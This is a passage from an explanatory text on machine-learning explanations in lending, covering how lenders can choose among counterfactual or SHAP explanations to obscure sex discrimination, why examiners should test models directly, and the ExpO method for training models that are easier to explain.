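- She would have got the loan if her income had been 2.
- She would have got the loan if she had been a man.

The lender will send her the income explanation, which is faithful to the model and shows her how to get a loan but conceals the grounds she would have for a lawsuit.

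Bordt, Finck and colleagues show how much freedom a real lender would have in choosing an explanation. On a standard dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants with 20 features, a common black-box model gave every applicant more than 100 different counterfactuals. The lender could also choose a different explainer, change an explainer's settings, or choose another predictor. They found that a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94 per cent of their predictions about diabetes but could get quite different SHAP explanations even where they agreed. In a small artificial example with two groups of people, changing the reference data from one group to everyone moved almost all the attribution from one feature to the other.

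They conclude that a complicated black box has no single true reason for a decision, so a regulator can't prove that the bank chose the wrong explanation. They advise an examiner who can query the model to ignore the bank's explanations and test its decisions. In the example above, an examiner could resubmit the woman's application with the sex changed and would see the refusal become an approval.

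This advice is sound, but it depends on the separation, because the examiner's test is an explanation in the sense used here. Bordt, Finck and colleagues admit that such tests may resemble explanation algorithms, but say the important difference is that the examiner designs them, not the bank. The danger therefore comes from letting the bank choose every argument of the function. Whether a man with the same application would have got the loan is a matter of fact, even if the bank would have preferred a different question.

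The remedy doesn't help the refused woman, who can't query the model herself and may not suspect that she should ask about sex. If the lender had to publish an interpretable model, she could see both income requirements, and the lender could not show her only one. Bordt, Finck and colleagues expect interpretable models to be harder to manipulate in this way, but they knew of no research that had tested this in adversarial settings. In cooperative settings, such as a team debugging its own model, the freedom to try many explainers is mostly useful.

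### Training a model to be easier to explain

Explanation doesn't have to wait until training is over, even for a neural network. Plumb and colleagues developed a method called ExpO, which rewards a model during training for being easy to explain. It looks for the model f that minimises

average of [L(f, xᵢ, yᵢ) + γ · R(f, Nᵢ)]

over the training examples. L is the usual penalty for predicting the outcome yᵢ badly. R is a penalty for being hard to explain near xᵢ, and γ sets how much that matters. To calculate R, the computer fits a straight line to f in a neighbourhood Nᵢ around the example, much as LIME does, and takes the average squared distance between the line and f. For images, a different version penalises outputs that vary a lot between similar inputs.

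LIME's coefficients for the lender that approves incomes of at least 1.5 varied so much because the cut-off is abrupt. A network trained with ExpO would tend to have a gentler slope, so different samples would give more similar coefficients.

Plumb and colleagues tried the method on nine datasets. On the eight non-image datasets, it made local explanations at least 25 per cent more faithful. Predictions became slightly more accurate, probably because penalising abrupt changes can reduce estimation error, just as restricting the choice to readable models can. MAPLE's explanations also improved, although it chooses its neighbourhoods differently from LIME. Fitting a line at every training example is slow when there are many features, so a faster version varies one randomly chosen feature at a time.

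*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) applies a similar idea to disagreement between explainers, by training networks so that different explainers give more similar results. This changes the predictor but not the explainers. It could help a user who doesn't know which explainer to choose, but two explainers that give similar results may still both fail to answer the user's question.

These methods show that prediction and explanation are distinct but not independent problems. In ExpO, L compares the model with recorded outcomes, while R doesn't use them. If the two penalties measured the same thing, γ would be unnecessary. But both depend on f, so a developer who considers only L still affects R, and a choice that improves the predictions can make the model easier or harder to explain.

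The improvement is also limited to the kind of explanation that R measures. A network that is nearly linear around each applicant may still require higher incomes from women, and ExpO does not stop an applicant from mistaking the weight on an allowance for a fact about borrowers. A dishonest lender could also use the same freedom to train its model to produce innocent-looking explanations. Bordt, Finck and colleagues point out that many explainers run the model on inputs unlike any real applicant, where a lender can alter the outputs without changing any actual decision. This risk is a further reason for examiners to choose their own questions and to test the model on real applications.
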